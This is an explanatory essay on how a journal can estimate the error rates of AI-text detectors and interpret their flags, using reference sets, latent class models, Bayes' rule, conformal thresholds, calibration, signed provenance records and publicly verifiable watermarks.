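The simplest protection is to have the company keep running the version that the journal tested. If the company won't agree, the editors can at least save the version number with every verdict. They can also submit the same set of perhaps 100 texts every week. If the scores suddenly change, the company has probably updated the detector, and the journal should repeat its full test before acting on new flags. The company may eventually train on texts that it sees every week, so the journal should keep the texts for the full test out of this set.

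A second check is to mix reviews of known origin into the real submissions. Each month, someone could add 50 archived reviews and 50 newly generated ones, with dates and names replaced. These go through the same file conversion, software settings and staff as everything else, so they reveal mistakes that a separate test would miss. One person has to keep a list of the added reviews so that nobody accuses a reviewer from 2017 of using AI. After a year, the detector will have processed 600 archived reviews. If it has flagged none of them and its version has not changed, the rule of three puts its false positive rate below 0.5%.

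The journal should also retest whenever a widely used new model comes out. This requires only new AI reviews, because a new model doesn't directly change the false positive rate on human text. A hundred reviews for each prompting method give a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the detector misses 25 of them, the true rate is probably between 17% and 34%. After such a result, the editors can still give a flag as much weight as before, but they have less reason to assume that a person wrote the unflagged reviews.

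## Estimating error rates when no item's origin is known

The journal's archive shows how often a detector wrongly flags people. The journal can test how often the detector catches AI only on reviews it generated itself, which may not resemble the AI-written reviews people submit. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) had the same difficulty. It measured false positives on essays from before ChatGPT, but could not measure misses without knowing which later applicants had used AI. Organisations that have no old archive can still learn something by comparing detectors with each other, as physicists once did with thermometers.

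### Thermometers without a true temperature

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how early thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between them into equal degrees. Thermometers with different liquids then disagreed everywhere in between. When mercury showed 50°C, alcohol showed 44°C and water 26°C. Nobody could find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature.

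In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this problem by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the temperature each mixture should reach. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. But he assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton later disputed this assumption, and nobody could test it without a thermometer they already trusted.

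In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. At a temperature where an air thermometer showed 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another, made of different glass, read 354°C. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other even when Regnault changed the density of the air inside. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, points out that this showed only that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, not that they were correct.

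The journal can run the same kind of test on a detector without knowing who wrote the reviews. It can submit each review twice, once as received and once with different formatting, and count how often the verdict changes. This would have revealed the effects of Kirichenko's emphasis markers and the Czech essays' non-breaking spaces. A detector that fails this test is unreliable no matter who wrote the reviews, but passing is weak evidence that it works, since a useless program that flagged every review containing "notably" would also pass.

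Regnault's test also assumes only one right answer, because a body cannot have two temperatures at once. Two good detectors may disagree about a review that a person and a model wrote together, because they differ on how much help from a model makes a text count as AI-written. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran two detectors on 258 texts that people had written with a model's help. An open version of Pangram flagged 94% of them, and Binoculars flagged 34%.

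### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins drew a more sceptical conclusion from a dispute in physics. In 1969, Joseph Weber reported that a large aluminium bar was picking up about seven bursts of gravitational waves a day. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing. Weber found fault with all six experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five of them. Feiten explains in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Collins saw a circular problem here, which he called the experimenters' regress. Physicists needed a good detector to know whether the waves existed, but they could recognise a good detector only by whether it gave the right result, which depended on whether the waves existed.

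The journal's editors could fall into the same circular reasoning. Suppose one detector flags 12% of the reviews and another flags 3%. An editor who believes that few reviewers use AI will trust the second detector and then cite its result as evidence that few reviewers use AI.

Some of Weber's critics tried to break the circle by applying electrical pulses of known strength to the bars, and found their own detectors at least as sensitive as Weber's. Collins replies that this need not have settled the matter, because Weber could have denied that such a pulse resembles a gravitational wave. One physicist did object that a pulse acts on one end of the bar, while a wave acts on all of it. The same objection applies when a journal tests its detector on reviews it has generated, since these may not resemble the AI-written reviews it receives.

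By 1975 most physicists had concluded that Weber was wrong. Collins observed that they had judged the experiments partly by factors such as the experimenters' reputations, and inferred that no purely scientific criterion was available. Feiten reasonably doubts this inference, since people can use poor criteria even when good ones exist. The regress is only partial for the journal, because it can estimate the detector's false positive rate from old reviews, and that estimate doesn't depend on how many of the new reviews are AI-written. The regress is a bigger problem for estimating the true positive rate, and for anyone who has no known cases.

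### Two detectors at two journals

Medicine has a statistical version of this problem, because for some infections, including tuberculosis and influenza, no test is reliable enough to be treated as the truth. Walter and Irwig warn that treating the best available test as perfect and scoring the others against it biases the other tests' estimated error rates.

Suppose two journals each run detectors A and B on 1,000 new reviews. The first journal gives its reviewers less time, so more of them use AI.

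| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First journal | 291 | 99 | 89 | 521 |
| Second journal | 148 | 72 | 92 | 688 |

If the first journal treats B's verdicts as the truth, A seems to catch 291 of 380 AI reviews (77%) and to flag 99 of 620 human ones (16%). I set A's actual rates in this example at 90% and 5%, so the rest of the apparent error comes from B's mistakes.

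Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate both detectors' error rates without treating either detector as the truth. Each journal's four counts must add up to 1,000, so only three are free to vary, and two journals give six observations. There are also six unknowns: two true positive rates, two false positive rates and two base rates. One journal would give three observations for five unknowns, and many different answers would fit.

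The method works only if the base rates differ between the two journals, each detector has the same error rates at both, and the detectors err independently. Independence means that when a person wrote the review, a false flag from A doesn't make one from B more likely, and when AI wrote it, a miss by A doesn't make a miss by B more likely.

Call the base rates p₁ and p₂, and let J be a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The solution then takes four steps:

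1. At the first journal, A flags 39% and B flags 38%. If their flags were unrelated, both would flag 0.39 × 0.38 = 14.8% of reviews. They actually share 29.1%, an excess of 0.1428. At the second journal the excess is 0.148 − 0.22 × 0.24 = 0.0952. Under the assumptions, each excess equals p(1 − p) × J(A) × J(B).
2. Between the journals, A's flagged share differs by 0.17 and B's by 0.14. These differences equal J(A) × (p₁ − p₂) and J(B) × (p₁ − p₂), so their product, 0.0238, equals J(A) × J(B) × (p₁ − p₂)².
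3. Dividing each excess by 0.0238 removes the detectors from the equations and leaves p₁(1 − p₁) = 6(p₁ − p₂)² and p₂(1 − p₂) = 4(p₁ − p₂)². Base rates of 40% and 20% satisfy both.
4. J(A) is therefore 0.17/0.2 = 0.85. Since A flags 39% of the first journal's reviews, its false positive rate is 0.39 − 0.85 × 0.4 = 5%, and its true positive rate is 90%. The same steps give 10% and 80% for B.

Base rates of 60% and 80% also solve the equations, but only if both detectors flag human-made items more often than AI-made ones. Assuming that the detectors do better than chance rules out this solution.

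Real counts are noisier, and the method needs many samples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* simulated a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test. With 50,000 samples, the researchers expected to estimate a true positive rate of 70% to within about 5 percentage points, and a false positive rate of 0.1% only to within about 0.4 points. Testing 3,000 archived reviews and finding no false flags would give a more precise estimate of the false positive rate.

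Splitting reviews by the reviewer's country might produce groups with different base rates, but detectors may also make more mistakes on second-language writing, which would break the second assumption. It is better to add a batch of archived reviews written before AI text generators were available. The batch's base rate is known to be zero, so it adds three observations and no unknowns, provided that people still write much as they did then.

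### Combining several judges

With three detectors, one journal is enough. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, which gives seven free counts for seven unknowns: three true positive rates, three false positive rates and one base rate. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene described a general method in 1979 for doctors who assess the same patients. The judges can equally be detectors, editors or a mixture of the two. For yes-or-no verdicts, the procedure is:

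1. Give every review a provisional answer, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as correct, and calculate the base rate and each judge's error rates.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that AI wrote each review.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting a review with a probability of 70% as 0.7 of an AI review and 0.3 of a human one. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

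The model gives more weight to more accurate judges. Suppose the estimated base rate is 12%, and three detectors have true positive rates of 90%, 80% and 60% and false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. A majority vote would treat any review flagged by only one detector as human. The model gives a review a 53% probability of being AI-written if only the first detector flagged it, and 2% if only the third did.

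In its basic form, this method also assumes that the detectors err independently. If two of the three detectors make the same mistakes, the method counts their agreement as evidence that both are accurate and gives less weight to the third, which may be the only one that is right.

### Blind spots that detectors share

Suppose AI wrote 300 of the journal's 2,000 reviews, and 100 of those imitate the reviewer's earlier work so well that two detectors miss them all. Each detector independently catches 90% of the other 200, and neither flags any human-written reviews. Each therefore flags 180 reviews, 162 of which the other also flags.

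The first detector caught 162 of the 180 AI reviews that the second one found, so an analyst who assumes independence will conclude that the first detector catches 90% of all AI reviews and that there are 180/0.9 = 200 in total. In fact it catches 60%, and the total is 300. Data from a second journal with the same proportion of imitations would not reveal the error. The counts would fit the model perfectly, because its estimates would describe how well the detectors catch AI reviews that are not imitations.

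Detectors can also share false positives. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays and found an average false positive rate of 61%. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, whereas if their errors had been independent, they would have all flagged about three at most.

Checking how well the model fits is not a reliable safeguard against wrongly assuming that tests err independently. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Assuming independence typically overstated those two tests' true positive rates by about 9 percentage points, and in some cases by 40. A common diagnostic plot identified the correct pair only 12% of the time and wrongly identified the other two tests 65% of the time.

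Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, recommend allowing for correlated errors even when researchers are unsure that there are any. Their model gives each patient a hidden trait, such as disease severity, that affects how likely several tests are to detect the disease. For reviews, a similar trait might be how heavily someone had edited the AI text. However, their simulations used five tests. With two detectors at two journals, a model without correlated errors already uses all six observations, so the journal would need outside information about the correlation.

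It helps to choose detectors that work differently. Visokay and colleagues compared the open Pangram model, a trained classifier, with Binoculars, which relies on perplexity. On 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, the two jointly flagged 5,278, where independence would give 5,422. Their misses on AI text were moderately correlated, though, with a coefficient of 0.27 on one benchmark. The commercial Pangram 4 was much closer to its open relative. It missed 36% of the AI texts that the open model missed, but only 4% of those that the open model caught. Visokay and colleagues therefore left it out of their model, since it would have counted much of the same evidence twice. (AI models that grade other models' answers can share mistakes in the same way.)

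Detectors used together must be informative as well as different, because a coin toss errs independently of every detector but adds no information. Binoculars was close to uninformative on the web pages, although it had caught between 36% and 73% of AI texts on benchmarks. A watermark check's false positives have little to do with an AI-like style, so it may pair better with a trained classifier, though heavy editing can still make both miss an AI text.

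The journal can also do a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation under different assumptions to see how far the answer moves. In the example with 180 flags each, the result depends on how many AI reviews neither detector can see:

| Share of AI reviews invisible to both | Estimated AI reviews | Each detector's true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 90% |
| 10% | 222 | 81% |
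| 25% | 267 | 68% |
| One third | 300 | 60% |

The flags alone cannot show which row is right. The journal could get a rough idea by counting how many of the AI reviews in its own reference set both detectors miss.

Visokay and colleagues did a much larger analysis of this kind and estimated that 23.6% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. Fourteen of 16 alternative versions of their model gave between 22.3% and 24.2%, and the other two fitted the data much worse. But in a small pilot that let the false positive rate change gradually after 2021, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed. Without newer pages of known origin, the model cannot tell whether extra flags come from more AI text or more false positives. The large increase since 2021 seems secure, but the published interval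 understates the uncertainty about the exact level.

### Estimating the total

Once the journal has estimates of its detector's error rates, from a reference set or from one of these models, it can correct its count of flags. The correction comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. The flagged share consists of AI reviews that the detector caught and human reviews that it wrongly flagged:

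flagged share = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The detector flagged 240 of the 2,000 reviews, or 12%. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the base rate is (0.12 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 12.4%. Other error rates give different answers:

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Base rate | AI-written reviews |
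|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 13.3% | 267 |
| 90% | 1% | 12.4% | 247 |
| 90% | 3% | 10.3% | 207 |
| 75% | 1% | 14.9% | 297 |
| 60% | 1% | 18.6% | 373 |

An error rate from somebody else's test can therefore be badly misleading. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram model's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on English benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, the model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. If the journal's false positive rate were 12%, all 240 flags could be mistakes.

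The false positive rate matters most when AI text is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that at a base rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. The correction is also unstable when a detector flags human and AI text at similar rates, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. The old RoBERTa detector flagged 95% of human passages and about 99% of AI ones. The correction divides by that difference, 0.04, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of 25 points in the estimated base rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that no correction can recover the true rate if a detector flags nothing.

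When the error rates are well known, the estimated total can be quite precise even though each verdict remains uncertain. If the detector catches 90% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the journal would expect about 247 AI-written reviews, of which the detector catches 222 and misses 25. It would also expect about 18 false flags. The misses and false flags partly cancel out, and their numbers vary little by chance. The false flags would usually number between 9 and 26, and the estimate of 247 would usually be within about 14 of the truth. The calculation uses only the error rates and the numbers of reviews and flags, so the journal doesn't need to know which flags are false.

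This precision depends on the detector's mistakes being largely unrelated from one review to the next. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives clustered on particular websites, probably because the detector reacted to page templates. If the journal's review form triggered the detector in the same way, it could produce dozens of false flags, and a larger sample would not average them out. If the journal has ruled out such causes, it can reasonably report that AI wrote about one in eight of its reviews and use that figure to decide whether its policy is working, without accusing anyone.

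## Choosing a threshold and working out what a flag means

The journal can estimate that AI wrote about 247 of its reviews without knowing which of the 240 flags are right. But before writing to a flagged reviewer, an editor needs to know how likely that flag is to be right. That probability depends on the base rate and the detector's false positive and false negative rates, and the editors can raise it by choosing a stricter threshold.

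### How many of the flags are wrong

Let b be the base rate. AI-written reviews that the detector flags make up TPR × b of all reviews, and human-written reviews that it flags make up FPR × (1 − b). The probability that a flagged review is AI-written is therefore

P(AI | flag) = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule. Applied to 2,000 reviews and a detector that catches 90% of AI text, it gives the following:

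| Base rate | False positive rate | AI reviews flagged | Human reviews flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 1% | 222 | 18 | 7% |
| 10.3% | 3% | 186 | 54 | 22% |
| 1% | 1% | 18 | 20 | 52% |

The top two rows describe the journal's 240 flags, each with the base rate that its false positive rate implies. The bottom row describes a journal where AI wrote only 20 of the 2,000 reviews. More than half of its flags are wrong, although the detector is as accurate as in the top row. In a more extreme example from *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), a detector correctly classifies 95% of both human and AI essays. Its flags are right 16% of the time if AI wrote 1% of the essays, and 95% of the time if AI wrote half.

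People tend to ignore the base rate when they interpret a test result. In a well-known puzzle, a test catches every case of a disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes a known remedy, which is to work with counts instead of percentages. Of 1,000 people, one sick person and about 50 healthy ones test positive, so about 1 in 51 people who test positive is ill.

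An editor who knows only the false positive rate can still calculate the maximum number of false flags to expect. If people had written all 2,000 reviews, a 1% rate would produce about 20 false flags. The journal should therefore expect at most 20 of its 240 flags, or 8%, to be wrong. This limit holds whatever share of the reviews AI wrote and however many of those the detector misses.

### Combining a flag with other evidence

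Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before the editors run the detector, the odds that AI wrote a given review are 12.4 to 87.6, or 0.14. A flag multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often AI reviews produce that evidence than human ones do:

likelihood ratio of a flag = TPR / FPR = 0.90 / 0.01 = 90

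The new odds are 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 93%, as before. When the detector does not flag a review, the ratio is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1, and the probability falls to 1.4%.

Other evidence changes the odds in the same way. Suppose a flagged review cites a paper that doesn't exist, and that 4% of AI reviews do this but only 0.4% of human ones. Because the citation is 10 times as common in AI reviews, it multiplies the odds that AI wrote this one by 10, to 127 to 1, which is a probability of 99%.

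The ratio for a flag can also be much lower than 90 for a particular reviewer. If the detector flags a third of the reviews that the same person submitted before 2020, their false positive rate is about 33%, so the ratio is 2.7 and the probability is only 28%. Few reviewers have enough old reviews to estimate this rate precisely, but even two false flags on old reviews would be a good reason to distrust the new flag.

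Multiplying ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the true author is known. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first but reacts to the same stock phrases, and also flags 9 of the 18 human reviews that the first one wrongly flagged. Its flag then has a ratio of 0.90/0.50, or 1.8, and raises the probability that a review is AI-written only from 93% to 96%. An editor who assumed the two flags were independent would multiply 90 by 90 and put the probability at 99.9%. The journal can measure the 50% by running the second detector on archived reviews that the first one wrongly flags.

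The errors two detectors share are hard to predict. Visokay and colleagues ran both the open and the commercial Pangram model on 20,100 web pages from before 2022. The open model flagged 1,593 pages and the commercial one only 2, with none in common. A flag from the commercial model was therefore additional evidence, even though the same company made both models. Their misses on AI text did overlap, so two all-clears are weaker evidence of human authorship than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

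### A threshold with a guarantee

So far, the false positive rate has been something to measure. The journal can also choose a rate, α, and set the threshold to match. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, do this for AI text with conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no knowledge of how the detector works:

1. Run the detector on n reviews that people certainly wrote.
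2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounding up, as the threshold.
4. Flag a new review only if it scores higher.

With 999 archived reviews and α = 1%, the threshold is the score at position 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. When a person writes a new review, it and the archive make 1,000 human-written reviews, and the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The detector flags it only if it lands in one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower this probability.

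The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new human-written review could have swapped places with any archived one without changing the probabilities. The assumption fails if people write differently now than they did in 2017, or if more of the new reviewers are second-language writers. It also failed for Visokay and colleagues, whose 1% threshold did not hold on real web pages.

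The detector also needs a minimum number of reviews. With 99 reviews and α = 1%, the threshold is the highest archived score. With 98, the formula requires a 99th score that doesn't exist, so the detector can't flag anything and has to abstain. In general, n must be at least 1/α − 1. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) stress in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* that meeting this minimum makes a flag possible but does not ensure that the detector catches much AI text.

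It is better to have far more reference reviews than the minimum. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee is an average over all the reference sets someone might have drawn, so a user with an unlucky set can have a higher false-positive rate every time they use it. With 99 reviews, about one journal in 20 would have a true rate above 3%. With 999, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, with a 46% chance that it is above 1%. Using the 995th score as the threshold instead of the 990th reduces that chance to about 3%, but the detector will miss more AI reviews.

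*IdeaLens* (2026) uses a stricter rule of thumb. It sets a threshold only where the reference set is large enough to produce at least 25 expected false positives.

| Target false positive rate | Fewest human texts that allow a flag | Texts needed for 25 expected false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 500 |
| 1% | 99 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 25,000 |

The reference reviews should also be about as long as the new ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, study detectors that average a measurement over all the tokens in a text. Such averages vary more in short texts, so more human writing lands above a fixed threshold. If the average itself stays the same, a threshold set for a rate of α at length n₀ has this rate at length n:

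1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point, and z is the point with a share α of the curve above it, which is 2.33 when α is 1%. The 1% rises to 5% at half the length and 12% at a quarter of the length.

In one set of tests, a Binoculars threshold set to flag 5% of 200-token human passages flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. A simpler detector that uses only GPT-2's average log probability, with its threshold set the same way, flagged 1% of the 10-token passages because short human passages scored as less predictable. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average share of human passages flagged back to 5% at every length.

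But setting a separate threshold for each text length does not protect against other differences between texts. With its threshold for 50-token passages, the simpler detector flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news articles. Janga and Zhan also propose that a detector abstain at any length where it catches too little AI text to be useful. If a detector had to catch at least half of the AI text, only Binoculars at 200 tokens would qualify, with 59%. The AI text they tested came from two small open models, so these catch rates are weak evidence of how well commercial detectors perform.

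### Which false positive rate to choose

The journal's editors should choose α, because the choice is a judgement about fairness that can't be settled mathematically. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will tolerate. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compares how many AI texts the detectors miss. This is fairer than giving every detector the same cut-off, because a score of 0.7 can mean different things on different products. It also keeps the editors' decision separate from the technical comparison.

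The credibility of a cap on the false positive rate depends on the reference set used to choose the threshold. The strictest cap in the study was 0.01%, which allows only 0.2 false positives in 1,992 human passages, so in practice none of them could be flagged. A conformal threshold at that rate would need at least 9,999 human passages.

A company's default threshold may be stricter than an institution needs. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) tested Pangram 4 on mathematical proofs written by leading models, using text extracted from PDFs. Using its default labels, the detector caught 32% of the proofs. When the researchers lowered the threshold to allow a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 66%. They had only 3,000 human passages, so the new threshold rests on about three false positives, and the true false positive rate could plausibly be nearly 0.3%.

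The editors can choose a cap by deciding how much worse a false accusation is than a missed AI review. Suppose they think it is 20 times as bad. If a review has a probability p of being AI-written, accusing its author has an expected harm of 20 × (1 − p), and doing nothing has an expected harm of p. Accusing is better only if p is above 20/21, or about 95%. The journal's flags are right 93% of the time on average, so it should be stricter. If a higher threshold halved the false positive rate to 0.5% and still caught 88% of AI reviews, flags would be right 96% of the time on average, though those just above the threshold would be less reliable than that.

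The editors may prefer to limit the share of flags that are wrong (the false discovery rate). A cap on the false positive rate does not do this. With the same 1% cap, 7% of flags were wrong at one journal and 52% at another. The editors could instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Bates and colleagues show to be valid with conformal scores. Roughly, they would raise the threshold until the number of false flags expected if people had written everything is no more than 5% of the actual flags. For example, a threshold with a 0.5% false positive rate would produce, on average, at most 10 false flags among 2,000 reviews, so it qualifies if the detector flags at least 200. This limit again holds on average, not for every batch. *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026) offers similar control for detectors that compare a text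 with a model's rewrite of it, provided the scores meet a symmetry condition.

### Screening the same person many times

A rate that seems low for one text may be too high for a person who submits many. If a university screens 40 essays by an honest student at a false positive rate of 1%, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%

The errors may not be independent, because a student's writing habits carry over from one essay to the next. Suppose 1,000 honest students write 40 essays each. The university should expect 400 false flags whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the flags will fall on about 331 students, most of whom will have only one. If the errors depend entirely on the student's style, the flags will fall on ten students, each with all 40 essays flagged. A disciplinary panel could easily take 40 flags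 as overwhelming evidence, although they all come from one cause.

Essays written before ChatGPT suggest that a person's chance of being falsely flagged at least once can grow almost as fast as if the detector's errors were independent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports false positive rates per essay and per applicant for a programme that requires at least five essays. When the researchers counted Pangram's "mixed" verdicts as flags, the detector flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays and at least one essay from 6.3% of the applicants. With independent errors on five essays each, 6.8% of applicants would have had an essay flagged. For 2022, the detector flagged 2.8% of essays and at least one essay from 11.9% of applicants, compared with 13.2% under independence. These applicants answered several different questions, so the result may not apply to 40 similar laboratory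 reports.

A university can instead cap the chance that a student is ever falsely flagged. To keep that chance within 1% over 40 essays, it can allow a false-flag rate of 0.025% per essay, which works whether or not the errors are independent. A conformal threshold at that rate needs at least 3,999 human-written essays.

Running several checks on a single text raises the same problem. An editor who tries three detectors on four different lengths of the same review has twelve chances to get a flag. Mandap and colleagues describe two remedies. The editor can divide the 1% among the twelve checks, which requires at least 1,199 human reviews. Or the editor can fix in advance a rule for choosing the next check, put the scores on a common scale, and record each archived review's highest score. A new review is then flagged only if its highest score is extreme compared with those, and 99 archived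 reviews are enough. Both remedies let the editor see each result before running the next check, but only the first lets the editor choose freely among the twelve. Neither covers a detector that the editor adds after making the plan. Both limit the risk of a false flag on a single review, so a journal that screens 2,000 reviews will still get false flags.

### What "98% AI" means

Many detectors display a percentage, which people read as the probability that AI wrote the text. Schnell lists other possible meanings, including a rescaled model score, a ranking against some collection of texts, and the share of sentences that look AI-written. An editor should first find out which meaning the company intends.

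If the company does mean a probability, the journal can test it on a reference set by checking whether AI wrote about 80% of the texts that score around 80%. Scores that pass this test are calibrated. Suppose the journal scores 500 human and 500 AI reviews and groups them by score:

| Displayed score | Reviews | Average score | Actually AI-written | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 400 | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
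| 20–80% | 100 | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 80–100% | 500 | 98% | 90% | 8 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of reviews in each group, and here it is 7.2 points. This detector is overconfident at its highest scores, where an average score of 98% corresponds to an actual share of 90%.

Even a perfectly calibrated score gives the right probability only at the base rate used in the test. Huang and colleagues weight AI and human passages equally when they test their detector's calibration, which sets the base rate at 50%. To convert such a score, an editor multiplies its odds by the odds of the journal's own base rate, which are 0.14. A calibrated 98% has odds of 49, and 49 × 0.14 gives odds of 6.9, or a probability of 87%. At a base rate of 1%, the same score corresponds to a probability of 33%. The overconfident detector's 98%, which corresponds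 to 90% in the test, falls to 56% at the journal.

The scores may also add little to the flag. In the Chicago study, GPTZero flagged the same 0.7% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so hardly any human passage had a score in between. Calibration can fail when the texts change. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) found that a RoBERTa detector's probabilities were overconfident on a test set that differed from its training data. The journal should therefore repeat the calibration test whenever it remeasures the detector's error rates.

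## Asking for evidence that a person can check

Even if the journal has chosen its threshold well and 93% of its flags are right, a flagged reviewer can examine only a score. Some systems return evidence that people can check, such as a digital signature or a copy of a suspect image, though each system still requires them to accept something without checking it.

### Signed records of a file's history

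A provenance record is cryptographically signed information, attached to a file, about where the file came from and how people edited it. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded. A camera that follows the standard does three things when someone takes a photograph:

1. It writes a manifest, which is a list of statements such as the camera model and the time.
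2. It computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if even one bit of the image changes.
3. It signs the manifest, including the hash, with a secret key and attaches the result to the file.

Anyone can validate this record with software that uses the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the manifest. The software also checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers, then recomputes the image's hash and compares it with the signed one. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, neither the image nor the manifest has changed since the signing.

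*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, explains that a valid signature shows who vouches for a file, but not that its content is true. A photograph of a staged scene gets the same signature as a photograph of a real event. People can also sign false statements, for example when they add a record to an old file. Readers who see a newspaper's signature on a photograph therefore still have to decide whether they trust the newspaper.

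A missing record means very little, because a screenshot doesn't keep the record and some social media sites delete it from uploads. Records are also of little use for the journal's 2,000 reviews. The standard covers text only when it is in a format that can hold a record, such as a PDF or Office file, so a review typed into a web form can't have one.

### Which results to show the public

Young and colleagues asked what a validator could conclude if a company combined signed records with two backups. One backup is an invisible watermark containing a reference number, which leads to a stored copy of the record if someone has removed the original. The other is a fingerprint, a rough summary of the image that survives small edits and that software can look up in a database.

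The study lists 60 combinations of results that the three checks (manifest, watermark and fingerprint) could produce, allowing for errors and attacks. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 depended on a signed manifest whose hash matched the file. In some, the manifest was still attached, and in others the watermark led to a stored copy of it. A watermark or fingerprint without a matching hash was never enough for high confidence, because someone might have changed the image after the signing. These are counts of logical possibilities, so they don't mean that a third of real files would pass. The study predicts that most files will have no usable record until more cameras and programs add one.

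The study recommends that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that companies give the weaker signals to forensic investigators. One reason is the risk of "reversal attacks", which make real media look fake or fake media look real. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine news photograph, and the tool accurately records that AI modified the image. If a website reduces this record to the label "AI", it will lead people to dismiss a real event, even though no software has made a mistake. Viewers could see that the change was trivial if the website showed the original photograph and marked the edited area.

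This seems a sensible policy for labels that people see for a second while scrolling. It mainly disadvantages people whose genuine pictures have no record, such as a witness who films an atrocity on an ordinary phone. Young and colleagues acknowledge that audiences may grow suspicious of such pictures as records become common.

They also warn that a valid record is only as trustworthy as the device that signed it. A company's cloud service can protect its signing key and the program that writes the manifest. On a personal computer, the owner can usually alter that program, so a correctly signed manifest may contain false statements. Phones are easier to secure, and cameras with protected hardware can be too. Since version 2.3 of the standard, signing certificates can reflect these differences, but websites have no settled way to show them to viewers.

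### Watermarks that anyone can verify

An editor usually has to ask the provider to check for a text watermark, because the key used to find it can also be used to forge it. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) object that the person checking may not want to reveal a confidential text, and that the provider may have an interest in the result, for instance if a court wants to know whether the provider's model wrote something harmful.

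Their alternative hides a digital signature in the wording itself:

1. The model writes an opening passage as usual.
2. The software computes a hash of that passage and signs it with the provider's secret key, which produces a signature of roughly 330 bits.
3. The model continues in short blocks of, say, 16 characters, each of which has to carry the next bit of the signature. The software hashes each block to get a 0 or a 1. If the result is wrong, the model tries different wording. About half of all attempts succeed.

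Anyone can recover the bits by hashing the same blocks and verify the signature with the provider's public key. The journal could do this on its own computer without showing the review to anyone. It would need no threshold or reference set, because a false match would require forging a signature, which is practically impossible without the secret key. Someone could still copy a long marked passage into another text, and the match would be genuine but apply only to that passage.

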